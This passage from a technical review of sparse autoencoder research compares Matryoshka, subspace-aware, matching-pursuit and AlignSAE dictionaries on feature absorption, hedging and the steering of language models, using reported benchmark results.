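Bussmann and colleagues first tested the loss on artificial data with a tree of 20 concepts, where a child could occur only alongside its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE with 20 features each. For every batch, they drew ten nested dictionary sizes at random for the Matryoshka SAE, so the boundary of a nested dictionary sometimes fell between any given parent and child.

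In the ordinary SAE, the parents' features stopped firing when a child was present, and the children's decoder directions overlapped heavily with their parents'. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' features kept firing, and each decoder direction matched one concept with only small traces of others.

The second experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, feature 65 fired on words such as "she", "her" and "girl" and on names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The closest feature in a dictionary of 1,000 did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features with the same average sparsity also had features for both names, but its feature for female words still fired on them. This is a single example, but the Matryoshka dictionary was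 25 times as wide as the ordinary dictionary whose female-word feature missed the names.

The main experiment compared Matryoshka SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with six other types of SAE. The closest comparison is BatchTopK, which the Matryoshka SAEs also use. It keeps the largest feature values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. The table gives the results for 65,536 features at an L0 of 40.

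| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption almost disappeared, but explained variance fell by two percentage points and training took about 50% longer. The extra error seems to matter little at higher L0, where the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction.

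The decoder directions also overlapped less. Bussmann and colleagues measured each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature, and the average was substantially lower in the Matryoshka SAEs. They then trained meta-SAEs, the second-level dictionaries that Leask and colleagues had used to break decoder directions into shared parts. At a width of 36,864, these parts explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. That percentage grew with width in the BatchTopK SAEs but stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka SAEs.

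In the probing test, a classifier had to recognise a profession, language or sentiment from the single best feature. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0, but they did not beat every other type at every L0. The researchers also compared widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, averaging over three values of L0. On almost every measure, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as width increased, while the other types often got worse. In a small model trained on chess games, however, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than the others at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

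A feature's position in the dictionary also roughly indicates how general it is. In the 36,864-feature dictionary, about 32 features were active on an average token, and 22 of them were among the first 2,304. The average feature in that first group therefore fired on about 1% of tokens, while the average feature in the last group, which made up half of the dictionary, fired on about one in 6,000. Someone looking for a general feature to steer with could start with the first few thousand instead of searching the whole dictionary.

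### Two tests that remove a concept

The strongest evidence on control comes from two tests in *SAEBench*. Both set a small group of SAE features to zero and measure how this changes the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts a property from the model's activations.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classes, such as professions, with a probe for each. Researchers zero the features most relevant to one class and test all the probes. Suppose that zeroing 20 features for "nurse" lowers the accuracy of the nurse probe from 95% to 65% and that of the other probes by an average of 2 points. This means that the 20 features carried much of the "nurse" concept and little else, and a dictionary needs both properties to score well.

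Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data. If every nurse in the training text is a woman and every professor a man, the probe learns a mixture of profession and gender. Researchers then zero the gender features and check whether the probe gets better at recognising professions. Zeroing them also removes information about profession if the features carry it, and some of the bias remains if they capture only part of the information about gender.

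These tests cover two of the meanings of precision set out at the start. The group of features must contain the whole concept (coverage) and should contain nothing else (collateral). Steering a few strong features can change a model's behaviour even if the concept is spread over many others, so successful steering does not show that the group is complete. *SAEBench* therefore zeroes features, since a concept disappears only when the group includes everything that carries it. The main results use groups of 20 features.

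Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the other six types on both tests. This fits the earlier arithmetic for zeroing an absorbed feature. Under the idealised assumption that Matryoshka training removes absorption and causes no hedging, the two kinds of dictionary differ as follows:

| Intervention | Ordinary SAE with full absorption | Ideal Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the parent's feature where both occur | Removes nothing | Removes p |
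| Zero the child's feature where both occur | Removes p and c | Removes c |
| Add the parent's feature | αp | αp |
| Add the child's feature | αp + αc | αc |

The first two rows explain why Matryoshka SAEs should do well on TPP and SCR. The third row implies that they have no advantage when adding a general feature, because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction intact. In the fourth row, the Matryoshka SAE steers more narrowly, which may not be better. The child never occurs without the parent in ordinary text, so adding c to an unrelated passage produces the child without the parent, which the model has never had to process. Someone steering towards "Lily" might also have to add the feature for female names, whose direction an absorbing "Lily" feature would already include.

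The probes also read the activations directly, and the rest of the language model never runs. High scores on these tests therefore don't rule out poor text or text with no visible change.

Another test in the suite, RAVEL, does check the model's output. It transfers selected feature values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". If the edit succeeds, the output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. *SAEBench* scores how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, and averages the two scores. Matryoshka SAEs did best here too. However, training selects which features to transfer, and the edit copies many values at once, so the test is quite different from adding one feature at a chosen strength.

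The suite's unlearning test is closer to ordinary steering. It clamps features for dangerous biology to negative values whenever they fire, then checks whether the model fails questions on that subject while still answering others. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the suite's eight measures (absorption, probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), but not on unlearning.

### Hedging in the inner levels

The main objection to Matryoshka training comes from Chanin and colleagues' work on hedging. Each inner level is a small dictionary and therefore prone to hedging, so Matryoshka SAEs may reduce absorption by making hedging worse.

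The four-feature example shows the problem. It assumed that feature 1 writes exactly p, but the inner level has a lower error if feature 1 also writes a little of each child. With the frequencies used above, the best direction for the inner level alone is about

0.94p + 0.20(c₁ + c₂ + c₃)

which is 20° away from p. Adding this feature would push slightly towards all three children on every token. Absorption doesn't cause this problem, so for adding a general concept, a Matryoshka SAE could be worse than an ordinary one.

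Chanin and colleagues propose giving each level's loss its own weight:

loss = β₁·(loss at level 1) + β₂·(loss at level 2) + …

Equal weights give the usual Matryoshka SAE, and zero weight on every level but the last gives an ordinary SAE. Since hedging and absorption change the parent's encoder in opposite directions, some intermediate weight should make them cancel. In the four-feature example, an inner weight of β lowers the value of λ at which a hole becomes worthwhile from ½ to β/(1 + β), which is 0.2 at β = 0.25. A smaller inner weight reduces the pull towards the children but makes absorption easier.

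The experiment used a parent feature that occurred 25% of the time and three child features, each present in 15% of those cases. Feature 1 contained positive amounts of the children when all the weight was on the inner level, and negative amounts when none was. At β = 0.25, the dictionary was nearly perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that balanced weights can preserve the right features but not that training would find them.

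No single weight works best for every child feature. When the three children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best weight was about 0.17, but even at that weight the parent's feature absorbed a little of the rarest child and hedged towards the most common one. A real parent such as "starts with S" has thousands of children with very different frequencies, and Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each feature.

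They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 32,768 features and nested sizes starting at 128. Each level's weight was the next larger level's weight multiplied by a fixed factor. A factor of 0.75, for example, gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32 from the outermost level to the innermost. Over ten training runs per setting, a factor near 0.75 beat both equal weights and an ordinary SAE on TPP, probing and feature splitting, and absorption stayed low.

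SCR scores, by contrast, tended to rise with the factor. The two tests are supposed to measure the same thing, and Chanin and colleagues say they do not fully understand the discrepancy. Bussmann and colleagues had also found that smaller inner weights improved the reconstruction of activations but made SCR and absorption worse, and they recommended equal weights. Their innermost level was much larger, with 2,048 features instead of 128, so it probably hedged less, which may explain part of the disagreement. But if TPP and SCR can rank dictionaries differently, a good score on one is limited evidence of precise control.

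The cancellation also helps clamping and zeroing more than adding, because it happens in the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder clean, so it can't offset hedging there. A lower inner weight can still improve the decoder by giving the full reconstruction more influence on it.

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger artificial dataset, which has 16,384 concepts, hedging does not seem to outweigh the benefits of Matryoshka SAEs. Although these SAEs reconstructed the data poorly, their features were the best at detecting individual concepts and most closely matched the true features. Their performance fell at low L0, apparently because many features had stopped firing altogether.

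### HiPACE and the loss of specific features

The HiPACE study by Zhang and colleagues raises a different concern, that keeping the parent could make it harder to keep the children. Its threshold, introduced earlier, is λ = α²k/(k − 1), the penalty per active feature at which a single feature for the parent direction v gives the same total loss as separate features for k active children.

Suppose that Matryoshka training has already fixed the first feature to v. A later feature then has to supply only αrᵢ, the part specific to child i. Firing it costs λ and lowers the squared error by α², so it is worthwhile only if

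λ < α²

In a Matryoshka SAE, the threshold on λ doesn't depend on the number of active children. With α² = 0.25, the threshold for an ordinary SAE is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.31 with five, while for the Matryoshka SAE it is 0.25 in both cases. At λ = 0.3 with two active children, the ordinary SAE would therefore keep a feature for each child, and the Matryoshka SAE would represent both by their parent.

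This prediction does not contradict the drop in absorption that Bussmann and colleagues measured, because HiPACE uses "absorption" to mean the loss of separate features for child concepts. For steering, the Matryoshka SAE might offer a reliable feature for fruit but fewer usable ones for apples and pears.

The argument depends on the first feature pointing exactly along v. Zhang and colleagues say that this needs an extra assumption, and hedging explains why. In their model, the best single direction for a family of K children is

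v + (α/K)(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

For eight children and α² = 0.25, the angle from v is about 10°. It shrinks as the family grows, so the assumption is nearly right for large families and less accurate for small ones. Simulations reportedly showed the predicted shift. The main test on Pythia-160m used ordinary TopK SAEs, so it provides no evidence about Matryoshka training in a real language model.

### Steering generated text

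No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have steered text with both Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs trained on the same activations. Wang and colleagues compared AxBench scores across 90 SAEs, but none was a Matryoshka SAE. None of the five types they tested (ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK) was clearly best after feature selection.

The closest evidence comes from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE uses a nested loss with two levels and adds a term that encourages the first 20% of its features to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. This term favours a feature for the topic of a passage over a feature for the word "the". They compared this SAE with their own Matryoshka SAE, which had the same two levels but not the extra term, and with a public Matryoshka SAE for the same model.

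They steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 features from each SAE at nine strengths. Llama 3.3 70B graded each output from 0 to 3 on how strongly it contained the concept and on how coherent it was. The temporal SAE gave a better trade-off between the two grades than either Matryoshka SAE, and its features worked over a wider range of strengths. Steering with a medical research feature from their own Matryoshka SAE produced a sentence about kidney disease at a moderate strength and a long run of repeated digits at a high one. The temporal SAE's feature for medical case reports still produced a readable case report at the high strength.

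Absorption is unlikely to explain the difference. On the first-letter test, the average absorption rate was 0.28 for the temporal SAE and 0.25 for the Matryoshka SAE, with a spread of about 0.16 in each. Both rates are far above the 0.05 that Bussmann and colleagues reported, possibly because these SAEs had only two nested levels and an L0 of 20. In this experiment, coherent steering seems to have depended more on whether a feature stays active throughout a passage than on small differences in absorption.

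However, the features were not closely matched. Judging by their positions in the dictionary, about three quarters of the temporal features came from the general first level, compared with about half in the researchers' own Matryoshka SAE. The test may therefore partly compare broad features with narrow ones. Bhalla and colleagues note that the public SAE's features were much more specific, which could lower its concept grade. Some pairs were poor matches, such as a feature for words related to Colorado and one for the state of Ohio.

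Another method with the same name does not fill the gap. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, nest levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes. They reconstruct each activation from its single strongest feature, then from its two strongest, then four, and so on. Any feature can be among the strongest, so no fixed group of features has to reconstruct activations on its own. They also edited concepts in CLIP's representations of images, not in generated text.

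Researchers have adopted Matryoshka training at scale despite the lack of evidence on steering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes them as JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss.

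McDougall and colleagues list as open problems whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting and how steering with SAE features compares with ordinary steering vectors. Their evaluations cover reconstruction, firing frequency and interpretability, but not steering. The suite has residual-stream SAEs for four layers of each model, with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Researchers can therefore study how width affects steering in Matryoshka SAEs while holding the target L0 fixed. The release does not appear to include ordinary SAEs, so researchers would have to train them on the same activations to measure the effect of the nested loss.

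## Dictionaries built from subspaces, stepwise encoding or named concepts

A Matryoshka SAE gives each feature one direction, computes all feature values in a single pass and learns without labels. Other designs each change one of these properties. Subspace-aware SAEs give a feature several directions, matching-pursuit SAEs choose features one after another, and AlignSAE uses labels to tie chosen concepts to fixed features.

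### Concepts that need several directions

In the activations of Mistral-7B, an open language model, the names of the months lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. A ring takes up at least two dimensions, so no single direction can represent it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that some feature splitting occurs because an ordinary SAE has to cover the ring with many separate features.

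If a concept's activations lie on a circle, the number of features needed to represent it grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks. When only one feature may be active for the concept and the reconstruction error is at most 10% of the activation's length, each feature covers the points within about 5.7° of its direction, so the circle takes 32 features. If the allowed error is 1%, it takes 315. With two features active at once, four are enough for any accuracy, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes.

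For a concept with d dimensions and at most k active directions, where k is less than d, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions N satisfies

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here t is the length of the activation, ε is the allowed error, and C does not depend on ε.

A penalty on feature values can cause splitting even when enough features are allowed to be active. Take an activation of length 1 that lies halfway between two perpendicular features. Representing it takes about 0.71 of each, for a total penalty of 1.41λ, while a new feature along the diagonal would reduce the penalty to λ. The same difference favoured features for combinations such as blue squares. The proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty.

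### Groups in place of single features

A subspace-aware SAE divides its directions into groups of r. For group k, the encoder computes a vector of r numbers, aₖ = Eₖh, and the SAE keeps the few groups whose vectors have the largest norms. The decoder adds up Dₖaₖ over those groups, where Dₖ holds the group's r directions. Sparsity applies only to whole groups, so an active group counts the same whether it uses one of its directions or all of them. A separate penalty shrinks unneeded directions within a group.

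Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activations. Each activation combined four of 256 concepts, which had 1 to 16 dimensions each. Every dictionary had 4,096 directions. The table gives the average number of features or groups that represented one concept.

| Dimensions of the concept | TopK features, L0 of 64 | TopK features, L0 of 32 | Groups of 16, L0 of 64 | Groups of 8, L0 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
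| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

A 16-dimensional concept took an average of 1.2 groups of width 16, but those groups contain about 19 directions, so the fair comparison at an L0 of 64 is between 19 directions and 32 TopK features. The TopK counts in that column are close to twice the number of dimensions, as expected if each axis needs one feature for its positive end and another for its negative end, so there is little splitting beyond that. Severe splitting appears only at an L0 of 32, where four concepts share 32 active features and a 16-dimensional concept gets about half the features it needs. At that L0, the TopK SAE explained only 47% of the variance within those concepts, compared with 83% for groups of width 8.

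The researchers also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, all with 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120. The subspace-aware SAE had groups of six.

| Mean absorption | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Subspace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | 22% | 25% | 38% | 11% |
| Ten families of concepts | 53% | 55% | 46% | 24% |

The second row measures absorption beyond spelling, in families such as weekdays, colours and countries. It favours the groups somewhat because it scores a group of six directions as one unit against single features, whereas the first row scores individual coordinates for every design. At an L0 of 60, BatchTopK did slightly better than the groups on first letters.

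The high absorption figure for Matryoshka SAEs on first letters conflicts with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that absorption almost disappeared in Gemma 2 2B. Absorption in the ordinary SAEs also didn't rise steadily across the three widths, whereas it had in Gemma Scope. The model, the L0 and the version of the absorption measure all differ, so it is hard to say which difference matters. A fix for absorption that works in one model may not work in another.

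Grouping also had drawbacks. The reconstructions preserved slightly less of GPT-2's ability to predict text (98.7%, compared with at least 99.6% for the others), and short descriptions were less accurate at predicting when a group would fire.

### What steering a subspace takes

Steering with an ordinary feature takes one number, the strength. Steering with a group takes r numbers:

h′ = h + Dₖa

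The list a sets both the strength and the direction of the push within the group. Steering with a group of eight therefore means choosing eight numbers.

Dalili and Mahdavi avoided this choice in their steering test on Mistral-7B by averaging the month group's output over many month names to get a single vector. If the months lie evenly on a ring, averaging keeps their shared centre and cancels the differences between them, much as it does for split features. The test prompts had the form "The store closed in lamp. The store closed in". The researchers added the vector at the word "lamp" and measured the total probability of month names as the next word. They did the same for weekdays.

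| Prompt and intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated noun, no steering | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Unrelated noun, group's vector, α = 1 | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Unrelated noun, group's vector, α = 2 | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Unrelated noun, random vector of equal length, α = 2 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Real month or weekday, no steering | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Real month or weekday, group's subspace removed | 40.9% | 45.2% |

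The vector clearly promotes the right family of words. Removal was less complete, as projecting out all eight directions left about half of the probability. Either the group misses part of the concept or earlier layers had already copied the name to later tokens. The month vector could also override the context, raising the probability of months from 0.6% to 56.8% in prompts that called for a weekday. The vector wasn't compared with a month feature from an ordinary SAE, so the test doesn't show that grouping improves steering.

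It also doesn't show that anyone can steer towards March in particular. A group seems to hold the necessary information. In GPT-2, a classifier that read one group's six coordinates identified the member of a family, such as which weekday, 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. But a fixed vector will not do. Put the months 30° apart on a circle of radius 1, with January at 0°. The vector that takes January to March takes July to a point in June's direction, 1.7 times as far from the centre as any real month. To reach March from any starting point, one would replace the group's current value:

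h′ = h + Dₖ(a_March − aₖ)

This is the group equivalent of clamping. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating them inside a group leaves its output unchanged, so finding where March lies requires labelled examples. Dalili and Mahdavi changed calendar predictions by moving activations around the ring, but they located the ring in the raw activations rather than in a group. They leave steering with a group's internal coordinates to future work.

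### Choosing features one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. Their matching-pursuit SAE starts with the whole activation as the remainder, r = h, and repeats two steps:

1. Choose the feature i whose direction has the largest dot product with r.
2. Subtract its contribution: r ← r − (dᵢ·r)dᵢ.

Each feature uses the same vector of length 1 for encoding and decoding, so what remains after each step is always at right angles to the feature just chosen.

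Suppose a parent feature p and a child feature c are at right angles and the activation is 1.5p + c. The encoder first selects p with a value of 1.5, which leaves c. It then selects c with a value of 1, and nothing remains. The usual form of absorption cannot happen here because it requires an encoder that differs from the decoder.

Absorption would have to take another form, in which a child's direction is (p + c)/√2. The table gives the squared error for the same activation.

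| Steps allowed | Features p and c | Features p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0625 |

With two steps, the clean pair is better than the mixed pair, but with one step it is worse. Stepwise encoding therefore needs enough steps to separate parent and child.

Tied weights alone also prevented absorption in Chanin and colleagues' toy model. Stepwise encoding helps further when siblings' directions overlap. If another child has a cosine of 0.3 with c, a single pass with tied weights gives it a value of 0.3 on this activation, unless a threshold removes it. Stepwise encoding gives it a value of zero, because nothing remains of the activation after p and c are subtracted.

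Costa and colleagues compared SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts, including three parents with three children each. The ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs avoided this in some runs but pushed siblings' directions apart. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the concepts when siblings were at right angles and when their cosine similarity was 0.3. At 0.6 it only partly recovered the similarity between siblings, and at 0.9 it lost that similarity but still separated parents from children.

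### The toy result fails in language models

Costa and colleagues ran their main experiments on vision models, where stepwise encoding gave more accurate reconstructions for the same number of active features. For language models, however, Chanin (2025) found in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* that matching pursuit SAEs seemed very susceptible to absorption, even though stepwise encoding should prevent it. They also did worse than ordinary SAEs at detecting concepts using either one feature or sixteen, across more than 140 datasets.

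The number of steps may explain part of this. In the toy experiment, the encoder ran until almost none of the input was left to encode. A token in a language model probably contains more concepts than the encoder has steps, so the one-step row of the table may be the better guide to language models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found another problem with the matching-pursuit SAE when they tested it on their large artificial dataset. They put the concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. The other SAEs then explained less of the variance, but the matching-pursuit SAE explained more, even though its features matched the true concepts less well. They think the improvement comes from accidental overlaps, because at each step the encoder can pick whichever direction happens to fit the remainder, even if that concept is absent.

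No one appears to have published an experiment on steering a language model with matching-pursuit features. Adding a feature's direction would work as usual, but the effect of zeroing a feature would depend on the order in which the encoder selects features. With the mixed pair above, the encoder first selects (p + c)/√2 and then gives p a value of 0.25. Zeroing p would remove a sixth of the parent concept and leave the rest, as in partial absorption.

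### Tying features to named concepts

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) started from a list of concepts and trained the dictionary to match it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and on questions about six kinds of fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They reserved one SAE feature, or slot, for each kind and left 10,000 others free.

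Training begins as for an ordinary SAE. A later stage adds three terms to the loss:

- An alignment term uses labels to make the correct slot the most active one for each question.
- A separation term penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, so that the concept doesn't leak into them.
- An answer term requires the active slot's value to help predict the first token of the answer.

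To test steering, Yang and colleagues asked the model about one fact and added the decoder direction of another fact's slot. For example, they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and added the "major" direction. The swap counted as a success only if the model gave Stafford's actual major, and it did ("Dance").

At layer 6, swaps succeeded 54% of the time at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. (The abstract gives 94.8%, which doesn't match these results.) In many of the failures, the model gave the right kind of answer but for the wrong person. Including those, it gave the right kind of answer about 96% of the time at a strength of 2 and 87% at 10. Too high a strength therefore damaged the model's recall of the person more than its choice of topic.

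Yang and colleagues also removed each added term in turn. The table gives the best swap rate at any strength.

| Training | Correct slot most active, new phrasings | Successful swaps | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| No alignment term | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
| No separation term | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| No answer term | 17% | 72% | 100 |

With six slots, the chance level is 17%. Without the separation term, the slots still detected most facts but almost never steered. Removing the answer term instead left slots that detected nothing but steered fairly well at a very high strength. Supervised features can therefore show the same gap between detection and steering as features that an SAE learns without supervision.

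The gap was wider on questions with two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The correct slot was always the most active, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded with AlignSAE, compared with at most 2.7% with an ordinary SAE. Directions from a linear probe also did worse than AlignSAE. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model spreads this computation over many tokens, so steering at one token can't redirect it.

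### Side effects and the price of labels

Yang and colleagues checked for side effects by having the model continue neutral openings such as "The weather today is", with and without steering. A language model graded 70 of the continuations from 1 to 5. For the model trained on single-relation questions, steering towards the chosen concept scored 3.9. Fluency was about 2 and coherence about 1, with or without steering.

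They conclude that steering preserves quality, but coherence was already at the bottom of the scale and could not fall, and there were only five unsteered texts for each model. The fine-tuned model writes biographies whatever the opening, so the test could hardly reveal damage to other abilities. In the examples, steering mainly changed the first words. Steering the work-city slot produced a text that began with "Dallas, TX" and then continued as an ordinary biography.

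Another check measured how well the model predicted text from held-out questions and answers. Adding the slot that matched the question greatly improved the predictions, but adding a wrong slot did not. This shows that the slots have different effects, but gives little evidence about side effects on unrelated text.

AlignSAE's main drawback is that someone has to name the concepts and label examples before training. This gives up much of the reason for using an SAE, which is to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The free features can still pick up other concepts, but with the usual risks of splitting and absorption. Someone with labels could also steer with the average difference between activations with and without the concept, and comparing AlignSAE with that simpler method would show how much the dictionary adds.

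In a larger trial with 91 kinds of fact, the correct slot was the most active one 99% of the time on training examples and 76% on new ones. The two kinds of fact with the weakest results had only four and six entities to learn from. Yang and colleagues measured only detection and reconstruction in this trial.

The alignment term would also handle hierarchies poorly, because it makes the slots compete. If "starts with S" and "short" each had a slot and an example carried the label "short", training would lower the S slot's activation on that example, causing the same failure as absorption. A separate yes-or-no label for each slot should avoid this, but would require more labelling.

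### Failures addressed and steering tests

| Design | Failure it addresses | Steering test | Open-ended generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace-aware SAE | Splitting of concepts with several dimensions | Probability of months and weekdays as the next word | Not tested |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Absorption of a parent by its child | None published, apparently | Not tested |
| AlignSAE | Named concepts scattered over many features | Swapped answers to factual questions | 60 steered texts from models trained on narrow synthetic data |

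AlignSAE has the most direct evidence for controlling a short, known list of facts. Subspace-aware SAEs are more promising for concepts that nobody has listed, because they need labels only to locate a value, such as March, inside a group that training has already found. Neither method has been tested on a benchmark that scores whole replies, such as AxBench.
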